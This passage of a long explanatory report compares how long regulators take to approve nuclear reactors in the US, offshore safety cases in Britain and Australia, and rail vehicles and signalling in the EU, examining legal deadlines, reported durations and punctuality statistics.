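Two other rules concern hearings. In April, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed provisions that prescribed which environmental findings the presiding officer must make. An October rule covers contested hearings, which take place when someone successfully challenges part of an application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that these hearings often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in about six months. It will start them while its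 staff are still reviewing the application, so a dispute should add less time at the end.

The NRC is behind schedule in rewriting its regulations. The order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed February 2027 as the date for the final rules on environmental reviews and radiation protection. The NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July. Its chairman expected the commissioners to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

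### Kemmerer: 18, 22 or 24 months

TerraPower's application for Kemmerer, a 345-megawatt plant using its Natrium design, has three different durations depending on how the time is counted. The dates come from the NRC (2026), the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* and Nuclear News' *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025).

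| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies |
| 14 May 2024 | NRC accepts the application and plans a final safety evaluation for August 2026 |
| 26 February 2025 | NRC tells TerraPower that the draft safety evaluation is complete |
| July 2025 | NRC brings its target forward and aims for a decision by the end of the year |
| October 2025 | NRC issues the final environmental impact statement |
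| 1 December 2025 | NRC issues the final safety evaluation |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners authorise the permit |

The NRC staff issued the final safety evaluation 18 and a half months after accepting the application; they had planned to take 27. The NRC gives the technical review as less than 18 months, perhaps because the staff finished their work before they issued the document. The commissioners voted almost 22 months after acceptance and about two years after TerraPower applied. If the application is the first required step, Kemmerer would have missed the order's 18-month limit by five or six months.

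Published accounts also differ on how early the NRC was. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, counts eight months from the final safety evaluation to the original target date of August 2026. The American Nuclear Society counts five months from the vote to the same date. The vote was about two months later than the target date set in July 2025.

The order can explain only part of the improvement. The staff completed the draft safety evaluation only nine months after accepting the application, and three months before Trump signed the order. NuScale's second review also finished ahead of schedule, five days after the signing, too soon for the order to have made much difference. TerraPower's years of talks with the NRC before it applied probably helped, and none of the three durations includes that time.

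X-energy's application for a plant in Seadrift, Texas, is a better test because the NRC set its timetable after the order. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to review X-Energy's construction application within 18 months* (2025) lists planned dates of February 2026 for the draft safety evaluation, August for an advanced version and November for the final one.

### What a construction permit postpones

A construction permit lets a company start building before the design is complete. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis, and the NRC makes the findings its regulations require, mainly in section 50.35(a). The applicant must describe the main features of the design and the criteria behind it, identify any safety features that still need research, and present a programme for that research. It can leave other technical details for later if the NRC considers this reasonable. The NRC also needs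 reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve the open safety questions before construction is due to end, and that the plant can operate at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

TerraPower's subsidiary must submit the final safety analysis with a separate application for an operating licence, and Kemmerer cannot run until the NRC approves that application. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the July proposal would tie the detail in a permit application more closely to the findings that the NRC must make at that stage. Applicants might then prepare a permit application more quickly and leave more work for the operating licence.

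A permit covers some matters that a GDA does not. The NRC has examined the Kemmerer site and the plant's environmental effects, and the company may build there. The two countries' approvals therefore overlap, but no two match exactly.

| Approval | What the regulator has judged | What remains | Recent duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GDA (Britain) | A detailed design, for no particular site | Site licence and later permissions | UK ABWR, 47 months |
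| Site licence (Britain) | The organisation, the site and the safety case so far | Permission for construction, commissioning and operation | Sizewell C, 46 months |
| Design certification (US) | A standard design, for use at many sites | A licence for each plant | NuScale, 44 months to the final safety evaluation, six years to certification |
| Construction permit (US) | A preliminary design at one site | The final safety analysis and the operating licence | Kemmerer, about 24 months |

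The closest American equivalent of a full GDA is the technical review for a design certification. NuScale's review took 44 months and the UK ABWR's GDA took 47. The difference is small given that the reactors differ greatly and NuScale had already spent eight years in talks with the NRC.

The Kemmerer permit is a less suitable comparison for Natrium's GDA. The British regulators will have assessed the detailed design by the end of the GDA, whereas the NRC does not have to do so until TerraPower applies to operate the plant. A four-year GDA would therefore not mean that Britain needed twice as long as the United States to approve the same reactor.

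## Getting an offshore safety case accepted: 30, 90 or 180 days

Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha disaster came out in November 1990, more than two years after the explosion. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, he recommended that a new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case, and that companies should submit cases for existing installations "as urgently as practicable".

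For existing installations the process took another five years. The government made the regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a transitional period then ran until 30 November 1995. Until then, an installation could keep operating without an accepted case if the company had submitted one.

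Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that only one of 215 cases for existing installations and designs missed the submission deadline, by a day. The transitional period was meant to give HSE time to assess them. HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the end of it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. That is seven or eight a month over 30 months, but it doesn't show how long one assessment took, because many cases probably spent months in a queue.

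HSE estimated that compliance would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. That is £5 million to £6 million per accepted case, though the total includes repairs and changes to the installations as well as writing the cases.

### What British law asks of the company

The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set the current periods. The longest applies to production installations, which mostly extract or carry oil and gas. The operator must submit its case to the regulator, which the Regulations call the competent authority, at least six months before operation begins. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, and they assess cases as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

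| Submission | How early the company must send it |
|---|---|
| New case for a production installation | 6 months before operation |
| New case for a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig | 3 months before the company moves it into place to operate |
| Revision to convert a non-production installation to production | 3 months before it operates as a production installation |
| Revision to dismantle a fixed installation | 3 months before dismantling |
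| Revision that makes another material change to the case | 3 months before the change |
| Revision for a combined operation, in which installations work together | 6 weeks before the change |

In every row the regulator may agree to a shorter period, and the company also needs the regulator's acceptance before it can go ahead.

These periods bind the company, but the Regulations set no deadline for the regulator's decision, so a company that gives six months' notice may wait longer than that. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors under the previous rules, said that HSE aimed to assess major modifications within three months but had no legal obligation to do so. If the regulator accepted a case four months into a six-month notice period, the operator would still have to wait two more months unless the regulator shortened the period.

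The six months count back from the start of operation, which comes late in the project. A production installation begins operating when the company first drills a well that might release petroleum, or first brings petroleum on board. According to HSE's guidance on the 2005 rules, which used a similar definition, people may already be living on the installation by then. A company can therefore install and staff a platform while the regulator is still assessing the case.

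The regulator will also have seen the design of a new production installation much earlier. The operator must send a design notification in time to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. For an oil or gas installation, the operator must do this before submitting its field development plan. The regulator therefore considers a new platform twice, for three months during design and for six months before operation, and construction usually takes place in between.

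For more routine work, a company has to notify the regulator but doesn't have to wait for acceptance. It must generally give 21 days' notice before it drills or works on a well, or 10 days for some smaller jobs from a production installation. It can't start if the regulator objects.

### From day 0 to day 90 or 180

Under its internal timetable, the Offshore Major Accident Regulator plans to reach a decision by the end of the legal notice period. The days in the timetable appear to be calendar days, because a task limited to ten working days takes up about two weeks.

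| Stage | Non-production installations, material changes and dismantling | Production installations |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits the case | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Initial review | Days 2 to 15 | Days 2 to 15 |
| Specialists confirm what they will assess | Days 16 to 30 | Days 16 to 30 |
| Specialists raise issues | Days 16 to 40 | Days 16 to 85 |
| Company answers | Days 17 to 59 | Days 17 to 104 |
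| Stocktaking | Days 40 to 66 | Days 85 to 120 |
| Specialists finish assessing the answers | By day 80 | By day 170 |
| Managers prepare a recommendation | Days 81 to 85 | Days 171 to 175 |
| Decision | Days 86 to 90 | Days 176 to 180 |

An administrator assigns people to the case on day 1. Managers do an initial review and return the case if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise they write instructions telling each specialist which parts to assess. The specialists have ten working days to say whether they agree with the instructions, but they can start reading straight away.

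A specialist who finds a problem writes an assessment issue and sends it to the company for a formal answer. If the answer is inadequate, the specialist sends it back. The specialists record their conclusions by topic, and can't complete a topic until the company has resolved the issues on it. A manager then combines the conclusions into a recommendation for the decision-maker. Afterwards the company updates the case to include what it told the regulator during the assessment.

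The timetable for production installations is 90 days longer, and the specialists get all of the extra time. They can raise issues until day 85 instead of day 40, and they have 66 days instead of 21 to finish after the last date for the company's answers. Each change adds 45 days. In both cases the company has only 19 days to answer an issue raised on the last permitted date, so a company that needs a month for a new fire analysis may well delay the decision.

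The regulator deals with such delays at the stocktaking stage. The assessment manager compares progress with the planned dates and considers an extension if a specialist has raised an issue late, or if the company's answer is late or inadequate. The case manager must agree to the extension first, and then the company. The timetable is only a plan, so it doesn't show how often the regulator finishes by day 90 or 180.

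The regulator can plan to assess a safety case in months, when a reactor design takes years, partly because acceptance has a limited meaning. HSE's guidance on the 2005 rules called acceptance a matter of professional judgement and said that it did not mean the installation was safe. Under that guidance, the company had to show rather than prove that it had controlled the risks, and HSE did not verify the information in the case. The current Regulations also require the company to have an independent verifier examine the equipment on which safety depends, and much of that checking happens outside the 90 or 180 days.

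### Australia's 90 and 30 days

Unlike the British regulator, NOPSEMA has to meet legal time limits of 90 days for a new safety case and 30 days for a revision. The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), which took effect on 12 June 2025, set these limits for both production platforms and drilling rigs.

NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) describes how the regulator uses the time. Staff first check formal points, such as whether the submission comes from the facility's operator and whether the operator has agreed the scope of any independent validation. If something is missing, NOPSEMA may return the case or start the assessment late. Assessors then judge whether the case as a whole suits the facility and meets the Regulations. They generally assume the operator's information is correct. For a new case, they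 also examine at least three topics in detail, normally including two specific types of major accident. For most revisions, they focus on the reason for the revision.

NOPSEMA can ask for more information during its assessment. It must give the operator at least 30 days to answer questions about a new case and at least 10 for a revision. Its policy limits it to two rounds of questions on a new case and one on a revision. Assessors may exceed these limits in exceptional circumstances, for example if the operator has misunderstood a question, but they must record their reasons.

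### Whether questions stop the clock

The time the operator spends answering NOPSEMA's questions counts towards the 90 or 30 days. The Regulations require NOPSEMA to notify the operator within 90 days of receiving a new case, and the sections on safety cases do not exclude any days from that count.

Australian law provides a clock stop for design notifications but none for safety cases. Since June 2025, companies planning new production or greenhouse gas storage facilities have had to send NOPSEMA an early description of the design, and NOPSEMA has 90 days to comment. If it asks for more information, the days from the request until the last answer arrives do not count towards the 90 under the Regulations.

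These limits leave little time for questions. If an operator takes 30 days to answer each of two rounds of questions, NOPSEMA has 30 of its 90 days left to read the case, write both sets of questions, assess the answers and decide. For a revision, which has a 30-day limit, one round that takes the operator 10 days leaves NOPSEMA 20 days.

When that isn't enough, NOPSEMA can send a notice that it can't yet decide and propose a timetable, whose length the Regulations do not limit. NOPSEMA's policy requires it to give reasons and discourages using such notices to prolong the assessment of a weak case. If NOPSEMA can't accept a case and there is no other explanation, it takes this as a sign of poor quality and prefers to reject the case. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) confirms that a decision made after the 90 days would still be valid even if NOPSEMA had sent no notice,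 and the rules do not treat a missed deadline as acceptance.

NOPSEMA's *RMS Extract Dates for assessment 3761* (2021) shows how an assessment with a 30-day limit can run. The record doesn't identify the submission as a safety case, so the submission may have been another kind of document.

| Date | Event | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2016 | NOPSEMA receives the submission | 0 |
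| 7 December 2016 | NOPSEMA notifies the operator that it can't yet decide | 28 |
| 9 December 2016 | The 30-day period ends | 30 |
| 13 December 2016 | NOPSEMA asks for more information and sends a second notice | 34 |
| 25 January 2017 | The operator answers | 77 |
| 2 February 2017 | NOPSEMA accepts the submission | 85 |

Acceptance took 85 days, almost three times the nominal 30. The operator spent 43 of those days answering NOPSEMA's questions, and NOPSEMA accepted the safety case eight days later. NOPSEMA didn't ask its questions until the original 30 days had passed, so asking sooner might have saved some time.

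### The shortest and longest routes in Australia

The process is quickest when NOPSEMA accepts the safety case at its first decision, within 90 days for a new case or 30 days for a revision. The law sets no minimum, so NOPSEMA can finish sooner.

If NOPSEMA proposes to reject a case, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it. Under its policy, this means up to 180 days, after which NOPSEMA rejects the case. Resubmission restarts the 90 or 30 days.

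| Route | New case | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| NOPSEMA accepts at the first decision | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| NOPSEMA proposes rejection on the last day, the operator resubmits after 180 days, and NOPSEMA accepts on the last day of the new period | 360 days | 240 days |
| NOPSEMA notifies the operator that it can't decide within the period | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

An operator whose new case runs into serious trouble could therefore wait a year without anyone missing a deadline. Late validation can add to this, because if NOPSEMA has finished its own assessment but still lacks the independent validation it asked for, it ordinarily waits up to 60 days before rejecting the case. The figures also leave out the time spent agreeing the scope of validation before submission.

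Rejection is less serious for a revision than for a new case, because the previous safety case normally stays in force. The facility can keep working as before but can't make the change, whereas the operator of a new facility can't begin.

### What "100% in time" means

NOPSEMA's quarterly tables for 2025 show that it notified operators on time for all 15 new safety cases and all 99 revisions. Its *Quarterly Data Tables* (2026) show the same for all 22 revisions in the first quarter of 2026.

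This doesn't show that NOPSEMA decided every new case within 90 days and every revision within 30, because a notice that it can't yet decide almost certainly counts as being in time. Under the Regulations, such a notice is one of the two ways to meet the limit, and the tables count each assessment by the date of its first notification. NOPSEMA's *Charts* also uses the date of initial notification to measure punctuality and the date of completion to count decisions, according to its footnotes.

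The quarterly numbers support this reading. In the third quarter of 2025 NOPSEMA gave first notifications on eight new cases but completed only three, and gave first notifications on 35 revisions but completed 19. At least five new cases and 16 revisions therefore remained open after their first notification, unless the operators withdrew them. Some of those notifications may have been proposals to reject the case, which also leave an assessment open.

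The gap was larger in 2022. NOPSEMA's annual tables for that year give 92 first notifications on revisions and only 68 completions. Completions exceeded first notifications by 22 the following year, so most of the uncompleted revisions were probably late rather than withdrawn. At least 24 revisions seem to have been waiting for a final decision at the end of 2022. Operators submitted 88 revisions that year, so about seven would have been open at any time if each took 30 days. Many must have taken longer, though the tables don't give the average.

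The annual and quarterly tables also differ for 2025. Both date from 6 February 2026 and give 15 new cases, but the annual tables give 94 revisions and the quarterly ones give 99. The gap is five for both notifications and completions, which suggests that one set includes five revisions that the other leaves out. NOPSEMA warns that it may modify its data but doesn't explain the difference, so the two sets can't be fully reconciled. By May 2026 the number of notifications in the annual tables had risen to 95, according to NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026). Only the quarterly tables give the share notified in time, so the 100% figure applies to their 99 revisions.

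Acceptance rates may be more useful to a project planner than the punctuality figure. In 2025, NOPSEMA finished assessing 14 new safety cases and accepted 12 (86%). It accepted 81 of 99 revisions (82%). An operator that schedules work for the day after the 30-day limit therefore risks rejection as well as delay.

Most safety case submissions to NOPSEMA are revisions. Between 2016 and 2025, operators submitted 138 new cases and 759 revisions. Operators don't have to revise a case for every change. The *Explanatory Statement* says that an operator can handle less significant changes through its own procedures, such as a short-term change with equally good safeguards. NOPSEMA can also consent to an activity that departs from the accepted case if the departure creates no significant new or increased risk.

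### One submission at a time

Neither regulator will assess two safety case submissions for the same installation at once. The British timetable doesn't allow concurrent submissions. In Australia an operator may send a second revision while the first is under assessment, but NOPSEMA will reply that it can't yet decide and, if possible, propose a timetable.

Suppose a British company submits a revision on 1 March to add a compressor, and in April decides to change the fire pumps too. If the regulator decides on the compressor on 30 May, day 90, the company can submit the second revision the next day. The second decision would then be due on 29 August, more than four months after the company decided to make the change. An extension to the first assessment would delay both changes.

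Combining changes therefore makes sense. HSE's guidance on the 2005 rules set no limit on how much one submission could contain. A company could include all the major changes it knew about and say when each would take effect. This works less well for a company that can't predict its next change.

In Australia, the regulator, NOPSEMA, must also assess regular reviews. An operator must submit a revised case at the end of every five-year period, even if it has recently submitted one for another reason, and NOPSEMA assesses at least three topics in detail, as it would for a new case. British companies must also review their cases at least every five years, but they only have to send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. They need acceptance only if the review leads to a material change.

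### Environment plans are a separate approval

NOPSEMA also assesses environment plans, which have sometimes taken far longer than the periods for safety cases. *Offshore approval wait times reach 562 days* (Thomas, 2023) reported average waits of 562 days for exploration plans and 400 days for development plans, compared with about 180 days before. NOPSEMA had 42 plans linked to energy and carbon capture projects before it and had approved only five since a Federal Court ruling in 2022 created uncertainty about the rules.

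An offshore project may need both approvals, so a company could wait more than a year for NOPSEMA even if its safety case took 90 days. The 562 days don't belong in an average for safety cases because they arose from a dispute over environmental regulations. More recently, NOPSEMA's *EPBC Streamlining Performance Report 2025-26* recorded that the regulator gave all its decision notices on environment plans and offshore project proposals within the legal time limits. As with safety cases, a company can't work out from that percentage how many days to allow.

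## Getting a railway, a train or a signalling system approved: days to four years

Rail approvals in the European Union take from about three working days to four years. The quickest are for vehicles that match an already authorised type, because the authority has little new to assess, as with offshore revisions. The longest figures are for trains that receive new signalling equipment, and they include the time companies spend preparing the evidence.

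### The company, the train and the signalling

In Britain, ORR issues the safety certificates that train operators need. In the EU, a company that will operate in several countries applies to the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) for its certificate. ERA (2024) reported that it had issued 239 certificates in its first five years in this role, from June 2019.

Each train also needs a vehicle authorisation. According to the European Commission's *Progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025), ERA authorises locomotives and passenger trains that will run in more than one member state. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national safety authority. ERA or the national authority first authorises a vehicle type, then authorises the vehicles built to that type after a short check that they conform to it.

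Under the signalling standard EN 50129, engineers write safety cases at three levels. A generic product case might cover a computer that controls points and signals, wherever a railway installs it. A generic application case covers that computer configured for a class of uses, such as main lines under one country's signalling rules. A specific application case covers a single installation, such as one station. How long the station's case takes depends heavily on whether the generic cases already exist.

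Railways in the EU are gradually replacing their national signalling systems with the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which combines train control with a radio link. Before a railway invites tenders for ERTMS equipment along the track, ERA checks that the planned solution meets the European specifications. The national authority later authorises the railway to put the finished system into service.

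ERA issued its first two trackside approvals in 2021. The European Commission counted 19 approvals and 125 open applications by June 2024, while ERA's own figures for that month were 15 and 105. On the Commission's figures, ERA issued 17 approvals in two and a half years, and at that rate it would need about 18 years to clear the open applications. The 18 years is not an estimate of how long one approval takes, because a railway can apply long before it is ready to order equipment, and one application can cover a whole network.

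Great Britain has its own system for approving trains, so the EU limits and durations below don't show how long ORR takes to approve a train for the British main line. The Department for Transport's *NTSN Rolling Stock Locomotive and Passenger* (2025), which contains British technical requirements for trains, is based on the Railways (Interoperability) Regulations 2011. Northern Ireland is different because ERA has an agreement on vehicle authorisations with the authority there.

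### Legal limits on a vehicle authorisation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018) sets the time limits for vehicles and vehicle types.

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pre-engagement (optional): authorities check that the file is complete | 1 month |
| Pre-engagement: authorities give an opinion | 2 months after they confirm that the file is complete |
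| Company applies for authorisation | Up to 84 months after the opinion |
| Authorities check that the application is complete | 1 month |
| Authorities assess the application and decide | 4 months after they confirm that it is complete |
| Conformity to type: authority checks and decides | 1 month in total |

In pre-engagement, a company describes the planned vehicle, the networks it will run on, the rules it believes apply and the evidence it expects to supply. The authorities respond with an opinion, which fixes the versions of the European and national rules they will apply later. The company then has seven years to submit its application. If it changes the design in a way that affects the opinion, it must send an update, and the authorities have another month to respond.

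The company must also hire independent bodies to check its work before it applies. A notified body checks the vehicle against European specifications, and a designated body checks it against national rules. An assessment body examines how the company identified and controlled the risks. The company includes their certificates and reports in its application, and none of this work counts towards the legal time limits.

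ERA receives the application through a single website, the One-Stop Shop, and shares it with the national authority of every country where the vehicle will run. ERA examines the evidence on the European requirements, and each national authority examines compliance with its national rules. They need "reasonable assurance" that the company and its suppliers have done what the law requires, but don't have to prove for themselves that the vehicle is safe. If the company has changed an authorised vehicle, they assess only the changed parts and their effects on the rest of the vehicle.

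An incomplete application can take much longer than five months, because the four months for a decision start only when the company supplies what was missing. If the authorities report a gap at the end of the first month and the company needs three months to fill it, the decision is due eight months after the application. The authorities can reject an application outright if it is fundamentally deficient.

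Ordinary questions do not pause the time limit. The authorities sort the problems they find into four types, from a simple request for an explanation to a problem the company must resolve before authorisation. If they can justify a doubt of the most serious type, they may suspend the assessment and extend the time limit, but only with the company's agreement. If the company refuses, they decide using the information already in the file and may well reject the application. ERA can also suspend the process while it settles a disagreement with a national authority.

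### The times that operators report

The Community of European Railway and Infrastructure Companies (CER) represents train operators, infrastructure managers and leasing companies. Its members, who account for about 94% of passenger rail operations in the EU and several neighbouring countries, apply for vehicle authorisation and want a quicker process. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026) gives the following times.

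| Procedure | Legal limit | Time reported by CER |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by ERA | 5 months, for a complete application | 5 months |
| Conformity to type | 1 month | 3 working days on average, down from 5 |
| Pre-engagement | 3 months, for a complete file | 3 months |
| Exemption from a European specification | 4 months for the formal request | About a year in total |

The figures for authorisation and pre-engagement equal the legal limits, so either the authorities use nearly all the time they have or CER is repeating the limits. CER says authorisation by ERA "consistently" takes five months, which suggests it is describing experience, but it lists no individual cases. Either way, a company planning a project should allow five months, and longer if it expects serious questions.

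Conformity-to-type authorisations take much less time on average than the one-month limit, but CER complains that this is of little help to its members. An operator that promises a train for a certain date has to allow the full month, because it can't count on a faster decision.

Exemptions are the only procedure where CER reports that the authorities overrun. An operator may need one if, for example, a project was already well advanced when a new specification came in. The operator prepares a case for its own government, which sends a request to the European Commission. The four-month limit applies to that request, and CER says the process often exceeds it by several months. The national authority then generally needs another one or two months to issue the exemption. Much of the year therefore falls outside the four-month limit, so the authorities do not take three times as long as the law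 allows.

More projects now face this delay. The European Commission received 102 requests for exemptions between 2009 and 2015, and 228 between 2017 and 2023. Requests about the signalling specification rose from 25 to 163. The Commission takes the increase as a sign that companies struggle to meet that specification in full.

An average approval time across all types of application can be misleading. Between June 2019 and June 2024, ERA received 7,627 applications for authorisation, of which 6,942 (91%) were for conformity to type. If those took four calendar days and the others took five months, the average would be about 17 days, a wait that almost no applicant would have had.

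Punctuality figures also differ according to who reports them. ERA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021* (2022) records that ERA took all its decisions on safety certificates, vehicle authorisations and trackside approvals within the legal deadlines. EU-Rail's *V1.2 Intermediate Deliverable 2025* (2026), a preliminary study by the EU's rail research partnership, describes a German survey of 114 participants in a programme to replace train radios, 93 of whom worked for railway companies. The respondents said that authorisation had come roughly within the announced time in only 56% of cases.

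Both figures may be right, because ERA reported on its own decisions, while many of the German trains probably went through the national authority. An assessment that ERA extended with the applicant's agreement could also count as meeting the deadline. The German figure is probably a better guide to how often a project runs late, though it comes from one programme in one country.

### One to four years for an upgraded trainset

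The longest of these durations comes from a 2025 survey. According to CER, getting authorisation for an upgrade to a trainset with ERTMS equipment takes one to four years, including the time the company spends preparing documents for the notified, designated and assessment bodies and submitting the application.

The range is only a rough indication. CER took it from ERA's *Standard Inputs for Economic Analysis in Rail*, an inventory of typical costs and times for economists. Most of the values come from anonymous surveys of railway companies, and the data date from 2021 to 2024. ERA describes them as indicative and not statistically sound, and says that nobody can measure how representative they are. *Standard Inputs for economic analyses* (Potenza, 2026), a presentation for ERA, lists the response rate among the survey's difficulties. The range therefore shows what some companies reported,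 but not how many projects took one year and how many four. ERA planned a new survey on ERTMS for June to September 2026, with updated values by the end of the year.

EU-Rail used the same range to estimate how the time divides between preparation and assessment. Out of a total of 36 months, it set aside 6 for the authorities under ERA's process and assigned the remaining 30 to certification by the independent bodies. This split is a working assumption rather than a measurement. The 36-month total is also longer than the midpoint of the range, which is 30 months.

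The estimate is still useful because the time the authorities take is fairly predictable. If they take about six months in every case, certification takes about six months of a one-year project and 42 months of a four-year one, so almost all of the difference arises before the company applies.

Compatibility tests could account for some of it. Lines with ERTMS differ in detail, so a company has to show that a train's equipment works with the trackside equipment on the lines the train will use. In ERA's survey, these checks took 1 to 12 months and cost €300,000 to €700,000, and separate radio checks took 1 to 6 months. EIM's *ESC Position Paper* (2026), from an association of infrastructure managers, says that extra rounds of testing delay trains' entry into service and take up scarce test tracks and specialists. The Commission has asked ERA to simplify the checks.

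CER says that operators can't use the trainsets in daily service during the one to four years. This seems exaggerated, since a company can write much of the documentation while the train is still running. Train operators responding to EU-Rail's *FRMCS Deployment Questionnaire 2025* were concerned that a train might stand idle for up to a year while it waited for authorisation. The questionnaire received more than 60 answers from across the sector, 26 of them from train operators. At the €2,400 a day that EU-Rail assumes for a vehicle out of service, a year would cost about €876,000.

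Only the first vehicle of each type must go through the long process. EU-Rail assumes an average of 20 trains per prototype and a week for each conformity check. An operator with 20 identical trains might therefore wait three years for the first authorisation and about a week for each of the others.

### Radio upgrades on leased locomotives

EU-Rail also describes an unnamed leasing company that began upgrading the radios on its locomotives in 2022 and expected to finish in 2026. The new radios resist interference from public mobile networks. The locomotives cross borders, so several national authorities had to assess the change.

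One part of the project ran more than six months late because the authorities changed their minds about what evidence was required. In early discussions, ERA and some national authorities had agreed that such a simple change did not need a report from an assessment body, so the company left the report out of its contracts. After the target date for the decision had passed, the Slovak authority declared the report mandatory. ERA revised its view, and the Slovenian authority took the same position. The company had to commission the report, and the assessment period started again.

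In Italy the radio was connected to the national train protection system. The independent bodies had chosen a way to certify the change, and the Italian designated body had approved it, but ERA rejected that method and asked for a certificate covering all the train's signalling equipment. This added roughly six to nine months, and the process was still under way when EU-Rail wrote its account. For locomotives authorised in both Germany and France, a change in European law forced the company to start again, partly because it now needed French versions of some documents.

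These accounts come from the company, and the authorities may see the events differently. EU-Rail does not say whether the extra assessments revealed any safety problem. But early advice from the authorities did not protect the company from a later change of view. CER similarly complains that applicants can't rely on the opinion they get from pre-engagement.

Later locomotives were authorised about a week after the physical work ended, and with practice this fell to between one and three days. The workshop needed 5 to 10 days to fit each radio, so authorisation eventually took less time than installation. But the company first had to have every workshop audited and certified, and had to repeat this for each new project. In Italy, the designated body insisted on doing its own audits in addition to the notified body's.

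### Checking the same documents twice

CER says that after the independent bodies examine an applicant's documents and issue certificates, ERA examines the same documents again. CER wants the authorities to trust the certificates and limit themselves to periodic audits of the bodies that issue them. UNIFE, the association of European rail manufacturers, agrees, and says that the authorities often question these bodies' certificates and reports although the law does not require them to, which adds delay and makes applicants pay twice (UNIFE, 2026).

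Practice varies between countries. Of the eleven national safety authorities that answered EU-Rail's questionnaire, some expected to have enough staff for a coming wave of radio upgrades because they would rely on the notified bodies' analysis. Others said they had to do their own analysis as well, and were not sure they had the necessary experts.

Some overlap may be useful because the applicant chooses and pays the independent bodies, and a second check by a public authority offers some protection against a lenient one. Each body also sees only part of the vehicle's compliance, while the authority must judge the whole application. The 2018 Regulation is meant to limit repetition. Authorities may not prescribe what evidence goes into the technical files, and they may ask for further verification only if they can justify a doubt. When a company wants to use an authorised vehicle in another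 country, they may not repeat checks from the earlier authorisation.

Removing the second check would probably save less time than the complaints suggest. EU-Rail estimates that the authorities account for about 6 of the 36 months, so approving every application on the day it arrived would cut the total by only about a sixth. The saving could be larger in cases like the Slovak one, where the applicant has to return to an assessment body after a late objection.

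### Proposals of 2026

CER and UNIFE published proposals in January 2026, while the Commission was preparing to revise the law. CER aims for an authorisation process of no more than five months, but doesn't make clear whether this includes preparation. If preparation is excluded, ERA already meets the target by CER's own account. If it is included, the proposals would have to remove most of the certification work as well.

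| Proposal | Made by | Stage it would shorten |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities get 3 weeks to check completeness and 3 months to assess | UNIFE | Assessment |
| Authorities accept certificates without checking them again | CER and UNIFE | Assessment |
| One assessment covers the same change on many vehicle types | CER and UNIFE | Preparation and assessment |
| Approved organisations certify some of their own changes | CER | Preparation and assessment |
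| The company's own declaration replaces the authority's check of conformity to type | UNIFE | Conformity to type |

UNIFE's deadlines are meant to help ERA meet its own. ERA can't decide until the national authorities report, so in a project involving several countries, one late authority can delay everyone. UNIFE's three-month deadline would leave ERA one of its four months to combine the reports.

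Accepting a declaration of conformity would save only a few days per vehicle on average, but operators would no longer have to plan for a month's wait. CER proposes a milder version: ERA would still issue the authorisation, but the operator could run the vehicle as soon as it applied. ERA is working on automating the check, which could have much the same effect.

The proposal to assess one change for many types would probably save the most time. The French railway company SNCF had to replace the same radio module on 5,000 vehicles of 132 types. According to EU-Rail, SNCF sorted the types into 12 groups by how the module fitted into the vehicle, and obtained 12 certificates from the notified body instead of 132. The law did not allow the same grouping for authorisation, so SNCF still had to make 132 applications.

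Correcting a software fault causes similar problems. CER points out that one correction to a generic signalling application can require new authorisations for several types of train, even though the technical review is the same each time. It wants companies to update the certificate for the generic application and make only an administrative change to the others.

Railways will soon have to replace their radios again, and EU-Rail expects them to equip 50,000 to 100,000 vehicles with a new system by 2035. It estimates that equipping a fleet of 10,000 would cost €3.5 billion to €7 billion, with certification, authorisation and idle vehicles accounting for 45% to 70% of that. If each prototype covered 200 vehicles instead of 20, the total would fall to between €2 billion and €4 billion. These are preliminary estimates by a group that wants the rules changed. ERA has begun to develop a standard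 retrofit package, a reusable set of documents that describes one change for many vehicles. Both associations support the idea but say it needs more work.

CER's proposal for approved organisations goes further. It would let a company with suitable staff and procedures certify its own changes up to a certain size, under periodic audits. Only larger changes would need an outside technical assessment. CER notes that aviation has used this approach for decades.

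According to CER, the European Commission's transport department replied in June 2025 that it did not intend to keep scarce trains out of service, but could not compromise on safety and due process. The department also argued that simplification sometimes means replacing many national rules with one European rule. The number of national technical rules fell from 13,459 in January 2016 to 796 in June 2024.

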